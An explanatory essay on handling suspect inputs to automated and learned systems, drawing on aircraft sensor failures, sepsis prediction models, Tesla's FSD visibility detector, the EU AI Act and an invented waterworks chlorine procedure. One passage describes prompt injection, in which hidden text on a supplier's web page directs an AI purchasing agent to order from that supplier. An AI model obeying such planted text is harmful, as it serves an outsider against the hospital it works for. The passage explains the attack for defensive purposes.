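Operators need to know when the system has rejected data, even if the aircraft seems to be flying normally. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it is too late to control, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". At Perpignan, the automatic trim moved the stabiliser to its full nose-up position in about 35 seconds as the aircraft slowed, and the crew did not correct it.

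Operators also need to know which functions they have lost. During the Perpignan stall, the computers treated diverging airspeeds as a failure of all three air data units and changed to their most basic control mode. This stopped the automatic trim and left the stabiliser at full nose-up. A message to trim by hand appeared, but nobody did so, and full thrust pushed the nose up further than the captain could counter with his sidestick. BEA recommended studying how to improve the warnings for such changes, or the training in recognising them.

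The hardest case is when the computer rejects good data and keeps bad data. The A321 crew naturally began by switching off the unit that the computers had already rejected, which changed nothing. They needed to switch off a unit that appeared healthy because it agreed with another. A crew is unlikely to think of this unaided, so the manual has to describe the signs of a mistaken rejection and list which units to switch off. The operator also needs to see all the readings, including the rejected one, and an independent value to compare them with, such as pitch in level flight.

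## What changes when the outputs come from a learned model?

Engineers wrote the rules an Airbus computer uses to compare its sensors, so a manual can describe what the computer will do when two of them freeze. Training produces a learned model by adjusting thousands or billions of numerical weights until the model's outputs fit a set of past cases. The finished model applies the same arithmetic to any input in the right format. Usually nobody has decided what it should do when a temperature probe falls off a patient, and it calculates an output from the false reading as it would from a valid one.

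### Why a bad input still gets a confident answer

Logistic regression, one of the simplest learned models, shows how this happens. It adds up weighted inputs and converts the total, z, into a probability, p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An invented logistic model estimates the risk of infection from temperature alone, with z = −4 + 1.5 × (T − 37). The risk is about 2% at 37°C and 27% at 39°C. If a faulty probe sends 45°C, a temperature that hardly any patient survives, the model returns 99.97%. Its most confident answer is for the reading least like its training data. If the probe sends nothing, hospital software may fill the gap with an average value, and the model returns a reassuring 2%.

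Decision trees fail differently because they sort cases by thresholds. If a tree checks whether the temperature is above 39°C, it treats a reading of 45°C the same as one of 39.5°C, and the output looks ordinary. Hospitals use both designs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes a product from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software. The first version used a form of logistic regression, and the second combined many decision trees.

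A model that chooses among several answers usually divides 100% among them. If it can answer only "pneumonia", "heart failure" or "healthy", it must give a blank image one of those three answers. Suppose the raw scores for that image are 6, 2 and 1. The standard conversion raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives the first answer 97.6%. That figure measures how far the first answer is ahead of the other two, not how much the image resembles the model's training images. Developers can adjust confidence scores so that answers given at 90% are right nine times in ten, but the adjustment holds only for inputs like those they used to make it.

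### When every reading is correct

A learned model can also go wrong while all its sensors work. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, define dataset shift as a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it meets in use, which makes it perform worse. Their examples come from medicine:

| What changed | Example | Why a sensor check would miss it |
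|---|---|---|
| Technology | A hospital adopts a more sensitive blood test for heart damage | The results are accurate, but a detectable level now means something else |
| Records | Diagnosis codes move to a new edition | Each code is valid under its own edition |
| Patients | A city hospital takes over rural practices | The measurements are right for a different population |
| Treatment | Statins become common | Patients with the same risk factors now have fewer heart attacks |
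| Behaviour | Payment rules reward a diagnosis of sepsis | Staff record the diagnosis more often |

Many of these changes are gradual, so the operator can't notice a single moment of failure. Suppose a clinician checks ten outputs a week and the model's error rate climbs from 10% to 20% over a year. The share of weeks with two or more errors among the checked outputs rises from about 26% to 62%. No single week looks like a breakdown, and a clinician who remembers only the last few weeks can't compare them with the start of the year.

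The best-known case was unusually abrupt. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital stopped using the first version of Epic's model, which warned staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues explain in a letter that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was producing spurious alerts. The temperature readings were presumably still accurate. The hospital's committee for clinical AI, chaired by one of the letter's authors, made the decision to stop using the model.

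The extent of the model's deterioration is less certain than the letter implies. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan. Between the three weeks before and the three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. But the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, and the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. If 953 patients a day had still triggered alerts, the share would have risen to 14% with no change in the model's performance. The rest of the rise came from 410 extra alerts a day, and some of those patients may have been dangerously ill. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts cannot show how many alerts were false.

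The hospital acted before it had an answer to that, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable", according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital made things safe first and left the diagnosis for later, much as the unreliable-speed procedure tells pilots to do. It could do so because the flood of alerts was obvious. If the model had instead slowly begun to overlook patients, there would have been no surge of alerts for nurses to report.

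Accounts differ on whether Michigan decommissioned the model or only paused it, but the later history suggests a pause. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that all four health systems in their study, including Michigan, used the original model for live alerts until they introduced the second version, which Epic released in 2022. Michigan's data on that version begin in November 2024. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

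### Text, documents and tool results

Language models accept a kind of input that has no normal range. Consider an agent, a language model that can operate other software, whose job is to reorder medicines for a hospital pharmacy. It reads a request from a member of staff, looks up the ordering policy, queries the stock database and places an order. Each of these inputs can be wrong in its own way:

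- The request gives a quantity in boxes where the system expects tablets.
- The search returns last year's policy, which is genuine, well written and out of date.
- The database query fails and returns an empty list, which looks the same as an empty shelf.
- A supplier's web page contains hidden text that tells any AI system reading it to order from that supplier.

Security researchers call the last of these prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Developers can mark outside text as data and train the model to ignore commands inside it, which lowers the risk without removing it. The person who requested the task may never see the page.

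Errors also build up over a long task. If each of ten steps has an independent 1% chance of taking in a false result, about 10% of tasks will contain at least one. The agent may write an early false figure into its own notes and read it back later. An operator who treats matching figures in the notes, the order and the final summary as independent confirmation makes a mistake like that of Aeroperú's crew, because all three come from one source. Koyuturk and colleagues found that the user's own mistakes can spread in a similar way.

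### Four technical checks

Engineers can put checks in front of or behind a model to catch bad inputs before the operator has to. The simplest is a range and plausibility check. The software checks each value against fixed limits, then checks its rate of change and its consistency with related values. It would reject a temperature of 45°C or a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic, but it would miss anything false but believable. For a tool result, it can require a recent timestamp and an explicit sign that the query succeeded, which would have distinguished the failed query from the empty shelf.

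Software can go further by using a physical model to calculate what a reading should be from other measurements. It flags the reading if it differs from the calculated value by more than normal scatter. In level flight, for example, angle of attack can be checked against pitch. Medicine has fewer exact relationships, but the heart rate from a patient's chest electrodes should normally match the pulse from a finger sensor. If the electrodes show 80 and the finger sensor shows 40, the sensor may have slipped, or the patient may have an irregular heartbeat in which some beats are too weak to reach the finger. Staff can't tell from the check whether to adjust the sensor or treat the patient.

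Where no equation exists, out-of-distribution detection compares the input with the training data. A common method measures each value in standard deviations from its training average and allows for the way values normally move together. For two measurements with standardised values z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ:

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.9. If both values are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D² is about 2.4. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, D² is 45. A range check would pass both pairs, since 1.5 standard deviations is ordinary for either value, but the second pair almost never occurs. If the training data follow a bell curve, 99% of sound inputs have a D² below 9.2, so a threshold there would catch the second pair.

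The method flags unusual inputs, but an unusual input may be correct, such as the readings of a patient with a rare disease. It also misses a sensor frozen at a typical value. In April 2020 it might have flagged a change in the hospital's mix of patients, but a single patient with a fever would have looked much like one from the year before.

The last check is abstention, in which the model gives no answer when its confidence is below a set threshold and passes the case to a person. The deployer has to choose between answering more cases and making fewer errors. With invented figures for 1,000 cases:

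| Confidence required | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases left for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 70% | 850 | 50 | 5.9% | 150 |
| 90% | 600 | 12 | 2% | 400 |

The strictest threshold removes 88 of the 100 errors but leaves staff with 400 cases to handle. It also fails on inputs like the 45°C reading, where confidence is high because the input is bad. A rule based on the input itself can therefore be safer than one based on confidence. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed such a rule on Epic's advice. They discarded the second version's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because those scores varied too much. But the rule excluded 30% of patients with sepsis at Michigan and between 10% and 20% at the other three systems.

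Confidence is harder to define for a language model. Software can submit the same question several times and abstain if the answers differ, which helps when the model's answer is a guess. It doesn't help when every attempt uses the same outdated policy, because the answers will agree even if they are wrong.

### Why most flags are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when bad inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are corrupt, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones:

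| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, are right. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are corrupt, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of sound inputs that it flags:

share of flags that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

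Improving the catch rate hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. Even if a detector caught all 100 corrupt inputs, only 17% of its flags would be correct. If it caught 90 but cut its false-flag rate from 5% to 1%, 48% would be correct.

Published results for Epic's second version are close to this example. They concern patients with and without sepsis, not corrupt inputs, but the arithmetic is the same. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits and set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

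| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that triggers an alert | Other visits wrongly flagged | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, yet alerts there were right more often than at Michigan because the model wrongly flagged far fewer MetroHealth patients. The thresholds also differ widely, although every health system had tuned the model to its own past patients. A deployer who used Emory's threshold of 37 at Michigan would miss many cases that a threshold of 14 catches. The second version of the model still did better than the first at all four health systems, where 7% to 14% of the first version's flags were right.

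Counting each patient once makes a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes look more accurate. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Counted by patient, 14.5% of alerts were right, or six false alerts for each true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, about 4% were right, or 24 false alerts for each true one. These hospitals had not tuned the model to their patients, which probably made the results worse.

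An operator who has seen 24 false alerts for each true one can reasonably expect the next to be false. This is alarm fatigue, and it makes the detector less effective in practice. In the example of 10,000 inputs, checking every flag for five minutes would take 49 hours, or about half an hour for each corrupt input found. If tired staff check only half the flags, chosen at random, they will find 45% of the corrupt inputs, although the detector flags 90%.

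Hospitals often respond by silencing repeat alerts for a few hours, which Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the model's ability to rank patients by risk fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an early alert, and the silence then covered the hours when further alerts mattered. The measure may overstate the harm, because a nurse who saw the first alert might still be watching that patient. A hospital would need to know whether nurses do keep watching before it relied on silencing.

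A second check can reduce false flags without silencing anything. The software could repeat the measurement or consult another source. If this second test is as accurate as the first but makes independent mistakes, about 106 of the 585 flags remain, and 77% of them are right. The pair misses 19 corrupt inputs, compared with ten for the first detector alone. If both tests use the same sensor, their mistakes won't be independent, and the gain will be smaller.

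### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

Tesla's driver assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, depends on a detector of this kind. The system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver.

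The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating that software in October 2024 and moved to a more detailed engineering analysis in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the regulator is examining six more crashes that may be related.

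A correct alert can still come too late to help. A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 97 metres:

27.8 × 1.5 + 27.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 97

If fog has cut visibility to 60 metres, an alert that sounds when a stationary car appears is too late to prevent a crash. A driver who has come to trust the system and takes 3.5 seconds to react would travel about 152 metres before stopping. The alert has to respond to the fog, well before an obstacle appears.

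Tesla started developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This is weak support for the update, because the estimate comes from the manufacturer and the three crashes might still have happened. NHTSA also said in March that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and that gaps in Tesla's data might have hidden other crashes.

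NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, asks for the detector's thresholds, its counts of true and false detections, and the time between a condition appearing, the software recognising it and the driver getting an alert. It also asks which conditions the software cannot recognise, and why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Tesla may have wanted to spare drivers frequent false alarms, but the letter does not give the reason. NHTSA separately asks what trade-off Tesla made between reducing false detections and missing real ones.

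The letter also lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they match what the system can do. A driver who believes such a post has less reason to take over in fog.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In its letter, the regulator still called the defect "alleged". Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the inquiry is continuing and covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the first stage.

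### Which lessons carry over from instruments

The need for an independent source is almost unchanged, but such sources are harder to find. A driver's eyes are separate from the car's cameras, but fog and low sun impair both at once. Fog and low sun affect radar much less, so removing it took away a source that did not share this weakness. A second language model may have learned from much of the same text as the first. In a hospital, the patient is usually the best independent source, because a nurse can retake the temperature with another thermometer.

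Scheduled checks would have exposed the *Royal Majesty*'s error, and they matter even more for learned models because dataset shift may never trigger an alarm. Finlayson and colleagues want a hospital's AI committee to monitor inputs, outputs and accuracy over time, and clinicians to report when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgement. A daily count of alerts per patient would have revealed Michigan's problem, but would not have been enough to explain it.

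Operators of a learned model often cannot isolate one bad source. A pilot can switch off a faulty air data unit and fly on with the other two, but a model trained on 60 inputs may behave unpredictably if someone removes one, and the operator can rarely see which input produced the answer. Returning to normal is also slower, because a model that no longer fits its patients may need retraining, whereas engineers can clean a pitot tube overnight. The hospital can then run the model silently, as the Boston hospitals did, with nobody acting on its scores until staff have compared them with what happened to the patients.

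The largest difference is in the fallback. A manufacturer can measure safe pitch and thrust settings years in advance, because the physics of an aircraft does not change when its probes freeze. Many AI tasks have no equivalent, because no fixed setting makes an unreliable diagnosis safe to use or a summary of unread documents correct.

What the operator can usually do is stop acting on the output, and how safe that is depends on the task:

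| Task | What people can do without the model | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | Examine patients and order tests as before | They may recognise some cases later |
| Driving in fog | Slow down, steer and brake | The driver has to be attentive already |
| Reordering medicines | Hold the order and count the shelves | Stock may run out during a long delay |
| Reading 400 scans a day | Have specialists read them, urgent ones first | There may be too few specialists |

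Slowing down in fog is most like a pitch and thrust setting, because it makes almost any later mistake less harmful. Holding an order is also fairly safe for an hour or two. Stopping sepsis alerts is riskier if the alerts were helping. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in deaths.

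Unlike pilots, the specialists reading the scans don't have time to take over all the work manually. If a specialist needs ten minutes per scan without the model, two specialists working eight hours each can read 96 of the 400. They can't fully follow an instruction to "revert to manual reading", so the staff need to know beforehand which 96 to read.

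## What should the documentation of an AI deployment say about suspect inputs?

The hospital needs to write that choice down where the two specialists will find it. Governments have begun to ask for such documents, through both laws and guidance. Most of these texts require or recommend that the deployer have a fallback, but few specify what should trigger it, what to do first, or who may decide.

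### Advice for plant owners

The most detailed official advice concerns operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. On 3 December 2025 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped to write it. Four of its recommendations apply directly when an AI system has gone wrong:

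- Train staff to check the AI's output against alternative sensors, such as temperature, vibration or voltage readings or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is invalid.
- Write clear operating procedures for all operations, interventions and incidents, so that people know their roles.
- Set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety.
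- Add the AI's failure states to the plant's existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace it.

The advice on alternative sensors is the most useful of these for suspect inputs, because it gives staff an independent reading. The advice on thresholds needs more care, because a faulty input can hide poor performance. Suppose a model is used to keep the chlorine in drinking water at 0.80 milligrams per litre, and the plant measures the model's performance with the same sensor that the model uses. If the sensor freezes at 0.80, the model appears to perform perfectly however much chlorine the water contains. A threshold for abandoning the AI therefore has to cover its inputs as well as its performance, or be based on a measurement that the model does not use.

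CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that when an AI system controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved, and they say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

A worked example shows how easily a deployment document can leave out bad inputs. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its plan gives figures for downtime (25% less), maintenance costs (15% less) and network use (no more than 80% of capacity), but says only that erroneous alarms should be "rare". It does not mention faulty sensors or a fallback. The only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. A frozen vibration sensor could cause the opposite error by making the model miss a generator that is about to fail.

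The guidance is voluntary, as its disclaimer states. It refers owners to another voluntary document, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. That framework recommends that organisations show that a system can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, and that they assign responsibility for disengaging it. Neither document includes a procedure that a plant operator could follow during a shift.

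### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for "high-risk" systems. It divides the duties, few of which apply yet, between the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the deployer. According to National Law Review, a 2026 amendment moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 August 2028. It cites delays in technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

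The European Commission's edition of *Article 13* requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must state the accuracy and robustness that the deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, "when appropriate", give specifications for the input data. A sensor that freezes is foreseeable, so a provider would find it hard to justify leaving it out. But the article does not list the faults to cover or require a separate instruction for each one.

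*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, explains that the Act's wording is general because it covers so many techniques and uses that criteria suited to all of them are hard to derive. That is a fair defence of the law, but it leaves the provider and deployer to decide the specific content.

Article 15's robustness provisions require high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, inside the system or in its surroundings, and list backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Recital 75 in the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced by DATUREX, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when the system meets certain anomalies or goes outside predetermined boundaries, which the provider has to choose.

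The European Commission's edition of *Article 14* requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override an output, and stop the system so that it "comes to a halt in a safe state". Which state is safe depends on the job. Halting a system that advises on chlorine dosing is safe if the pump keeps running at a sensible dose. If the pump stops too, untreated water may reach homes.

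Most of the deployer's duties are in the European Commission's edition of *Article 26*. The deployer must:

- follow the instructions for use and monitor the system;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
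- tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk.

The duty to use relevant and representative input data fits suspect inputs poorly. A chlorine reading stuck at 0.80 is relevant and looks representative of the plant's normal water, but it is no longer accurate. A deployer could satisfy the wording by choosing its data well and still have no check on whether each reading is current.

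The Act also provides for three ways to stop relying on a system, and a deployer's documents should distinguish them. The overseer can reject one output or halt the system, while the duty to suspend its use falls on the deployer. If a technician can repair a faulty sensor within the hour, rejecting outputs is probably the right response. If the vendor's instructions are to keep using the model with that fault, the deployer may have to suspend its use.

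### Would the Act cover a chlorine adviser?

The Act's list of critical infrastructure includes waterworks, but only for AI systems that are "safety components". In 2026, the European Union narrowed that term to exclude systems used solely for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation where safety is not involved. The term still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

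A chlorine adviser seems to fall within the definition even if its vendor describes it as a tool for saving chemicals, because bad advice could leave too little chlorine to kill germs. The vendor might argue that a failure of the model alone endangers nobody, since an operator approves every dose. But this relies on the operator noticing the error, and people often miss such errors.

If the adviser is in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private water company could therefore run an unchanged older model indefinitely without these duties.

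Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but under the amended article they need not guarantee any particular level of it. A general course might satisfy this duty without teaching staff what to do when a sensor freezes.

### Medicine and aviation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses inputs indirectly. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. According to a summary by the training organisation CITI Program, the FDA wants the software or its label to state the required inputs, how staff obtain them, and the data quality needed. The output should also point out missing or odd inputs. That would help a clinician whose patient's temperature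 probe had come off, but not if the false reading were believable.

The FDA marks these recommendations as nonbinding. They apply to makers who want to stay outside device regulation, so they are not a general rule for medical AI.

Under the amended EU law, authorities must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components, but Articles 13 to 15 of the Act do not apply directly to those systems. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning is more specific, though it is only guidance. In it, EASA asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they have shown that the model works, and to alert users when they do not. EASA also asks for training and instructions on how to handle those alerts. Official texts rarely connect a technical warning to what the operator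 should do in this way.

### How specific are published instructions?

Developers often describe a model in a model card, a short document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The template covers the intended use, the test results, and factors that affect performance, such as the camera or lighting. It has no field for what the operator should do when an input is bad, so a complete card can still be of little use to someone with a frozen sensor.

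Some medical products do better. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. If the image quality is insufficient, it reports that, and staff retake the photographs or refer the patient to an eye specialist. The sign, the action and the fallback are clear, partly because a bad photograph is easy to recognise and a patient can usually wait.

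Epic's rule about missing blood counts for its second sepsis model is also an exact entry condition. It does not cover a blood count that is present but wrong, such as one from another patient's sample.

The two medical products have precise rules for inputs that are visibly poor or absent. Judging from only these three examples, a deployer will usually have to write its own rule for inputs that are present and plausible but false.

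### An illustration: the frozen chlorine sensor

The following procedure is an invented example for an imaginary waterworks. A real plant would have to set its own numbers with its engineers and its regulator.

The plant treats 500 cubic metres of water an hour. An analyser measures the chlorine left in the water about 20 minutes after dosing. The target is 0.80 milligrams per litre (mg/L), and the plant's minimum is 0.50 mg/L. Every half hour, a machine-learning model recommends a dose based on the water's flow, temperature, acidity and organic matter, and the analyser's reading. An operator accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the pump adds the chosen dose in proportion to the flow.

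Suppose the analyser freezes at 0.90. The model recommends 0.05 mg/L less chlorine, the reading does not change, and the model recommends a further cut. After eight accepted recommendations, or four hours, the true level has fallen from 0.90 to 0.50. Birgenair's autopilot made the same kind of error when it relied on a false airspeed. If the analyser had frozen at 0.70, the model would have kept recommending more chlorine. If it had frozen at exactly 0.80, nothing might have happened until the water changed.

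The entry condition needs a time limit, because a healthy analyser also repeats itself. Suppose it reports once a minute, and a healthy reading repeats the one before with probability r. If the procedure starts after k repeats in a row, then:

false alarms per day = 1,440 × (1 − r) × rᵏ

With r = 0.6, the choice of k makes an enormous difference:

| Unchanged for | False alarms from a healthy analyser |
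|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 3.5 a day |
| 20 minutes | One every 7 weeks |
| 30 minutes | One every 21 years |

Thirty minutes is short enough to be safe here, because the operator could accept at most two recommendations in that time, a change of 0.10 mg/L. The last figure in the table is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that each repeat is independent of the one before, while real water can stay steady for hours at night. The plant should measure how long its own analyser's reading has stayed unchanged while the analyser was working.

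**Illustrative procedure: chlorine reading frozen or in doubt**

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Entry condition | Start if any one of these is true: the reading has not changed for 30 minutes; it has not moved 40 minutes after a dose change of 0.10 mg/L or more; a hand test differs from it by more than 0.10 mg/L; you doubt it for any other reason. |
| Affected outputs | Do not rely on the recommended dose, the model's chlorine forecast, the high and low chlorine alarms, the trend display or the automatic compliance record. All of them use this analyser. |
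| Immediate action | Say "chlorine reading suspect" and log the time. Reject the model's advice. Set the pump to the last confirmed dose, which is the dose in use when a hand test last agreed with the analyser (1.80 mg/L in this example). |
| Cross-check | Within 15 minutes, take water from the tap on the main pipe and test it with the portable kit. Do not use the analyser's own sample line, which may be blocked. |
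| Fallback | Keep the pump in proportion to the flow. Test by hand every hour, or every 15 minutes if the incoming water changes. New dose = present dose + (0.80 − hand test). Wait 40 minutes before correcting the dose again. |
| Authority to decide | The operator on shift may reject the advice and fix the dose without asking anyone. If a hand test is below 0.50 mg/L, start the low-chlorine procedure and call the duty manager, who decides whether to stop the supply. |
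| Conditions for return | A technician has found and corrected the cause. The reading follows a deliberate dose change. Three hourly hand tests agree with it to within 0.10 mg/L. The model has received six hours of good readings. The duty manager and the operator both sign. |
| Record | Note when the reading froze, when someone noticed, every recommendation accepted in between, each hand test and each decision. Save the model's inputs and outputs. Mark the frozen readings as invalid, and keep them out of any data used for retraining. |

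The fixed dose serves the same purpose as set pitch and thrust in an aircraft. At 1.80 mg/L and 500 cubic metres an hour, the pump adds 900 grams of chlorine an hour, which the operator can work out without the analyser. The fixed dose is less dependable than a pitch setting because heavy rain can wash organic matter into the source, which uses up more chlorine, so the procedure includes hourly hand tests. If a test finds 0.65 mg/L, the operator uses the formula to raise the dose by 0.15, to 1.95 mg/L.

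The list includes the alarms because a quiet alarm panel would otherwise reassure the operator. The low-chlorine alarm reads the same frozen value as the model, so it stays silent while the true level falls.

The six-hour wait is needed because this model uses the last six hours of readings, so false values stay in its input for six hours after a technician repairs the analyser. An operator who went back to the model as soon as the display looked right would get advice based partly on those false values. A controller that used only the latest reading would not need the wait.

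### Keeping it short enough to use

This kind of documentation grows quickly. A model with 60 inputs, each of which can go bad in the six ways described earlier, has 360 combinations to document, and no one will search through that many entries during an incident. The AI Act requires instructions to be both "concise" and "complete" but does not specify which takes priority when the two conflict.

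Grouping faults by what the operator should do greatly reduces the number of entries the documentation needs. The chlorine adviser has five inputs and therefore 30 combinations, but it needs only three entries. A fault in the chlorine reading calls for the procedure above. A fault in the flow meter needs a different procedure, because the pump's fixed dose depends on flow. For the other three inputs, the operator can reject the advice and hold the last confirmed dose.

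Even the table above is too long to read in the first minute. The operator needs a card at the desk that lists the entry condition, the immediate action, the hand test and the duty manager's number, with a space where each shift writes the last confirmed dose. The rest can stay in the manual, since the operator will have time to read it once the dose is fixed.

### When the vendor does not say how the model fails

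A deployer can document only the failure conditions it knows about. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to negotiate contracts that require details of the AI's features, and say that a vendor should disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice. They also want contracts to state when a plant can disable AI features and to give control to "the operator". That term may mean the company, so the contract should say whether it includes the person on shift.

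A large utility may be able to insist on such terms, but a small waterworks that buys a standard product has little bargaining power. The amended AI Act helps in one situation, when another company adapts a system and becomes its legal provider. The original provider must then pass on known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An original provider could therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms, although a company that adapted the system anyway would be taking on the risk knowingly.

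Sometimes the vendor doesn't know either. Nobody may have tried the model with a frozen analyser, in which case a contract can only require someone to try. The buyer can ask short questions that have factual answers:

- Does the model notice if an input stops changing?
- What value does it use if an input is missing?
- How many hours of past readings does it use?
- Does the screen show when it has replaced or rejected a value?

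Most of the chlorine procedure would still work if the vendor refused to answer, because it is written around the plant's own instruments. Its entry conditions come from the analyser and the hand test, and its fallback does not use the model. Only the six-hour wait depends on information from the vendor, and a cautious plant could wait a full day instead.

### Duties without time or authority

A more serious objection is that such documents move responsibility to the person least able to carry it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Article 14 does not seriously address the limits of human attention, and that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more. Article 14 does name automation bias, but it requires only that overseers remain aware of it, and such awareness did not reduce omission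 errors in Skitka's experiments.

The FDA accepts a version of this argument. In its view, a clinician using software for time-critical decisions may have no chance to review the basis for a recommendation, so the maker can't rely on that review to keep the software outside device regulation. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

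A deployer can answer that question for its own system by comparing how long the operator needs to correct a fault with how long the fault takes to do harm. At the waterworks, the operator needs about 35 minutes to detect the frozen reading and fix the dose, and the chlorine takes four hours to reach its minimum, so the procedure is realistic. If the same model controlled the pump directly and cut the dose every minute, the dose would be that low in eight minutes, and no written procedure would make the operator fast enough. The document should then require an automatic limit, such as a pump that refuses any dose below 1.60 mg/L, and describe what the operator does after the limit has acted.

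The same calculation should include staffing. If an hourly hand test takes ten minutes and the analyser is out of service for 12 hours, the tests alone take two hours of work. One person on a night shift can probably manage that, but perhaps not during a storm when other equipment is failing, so the document should name the person who comes in to help.

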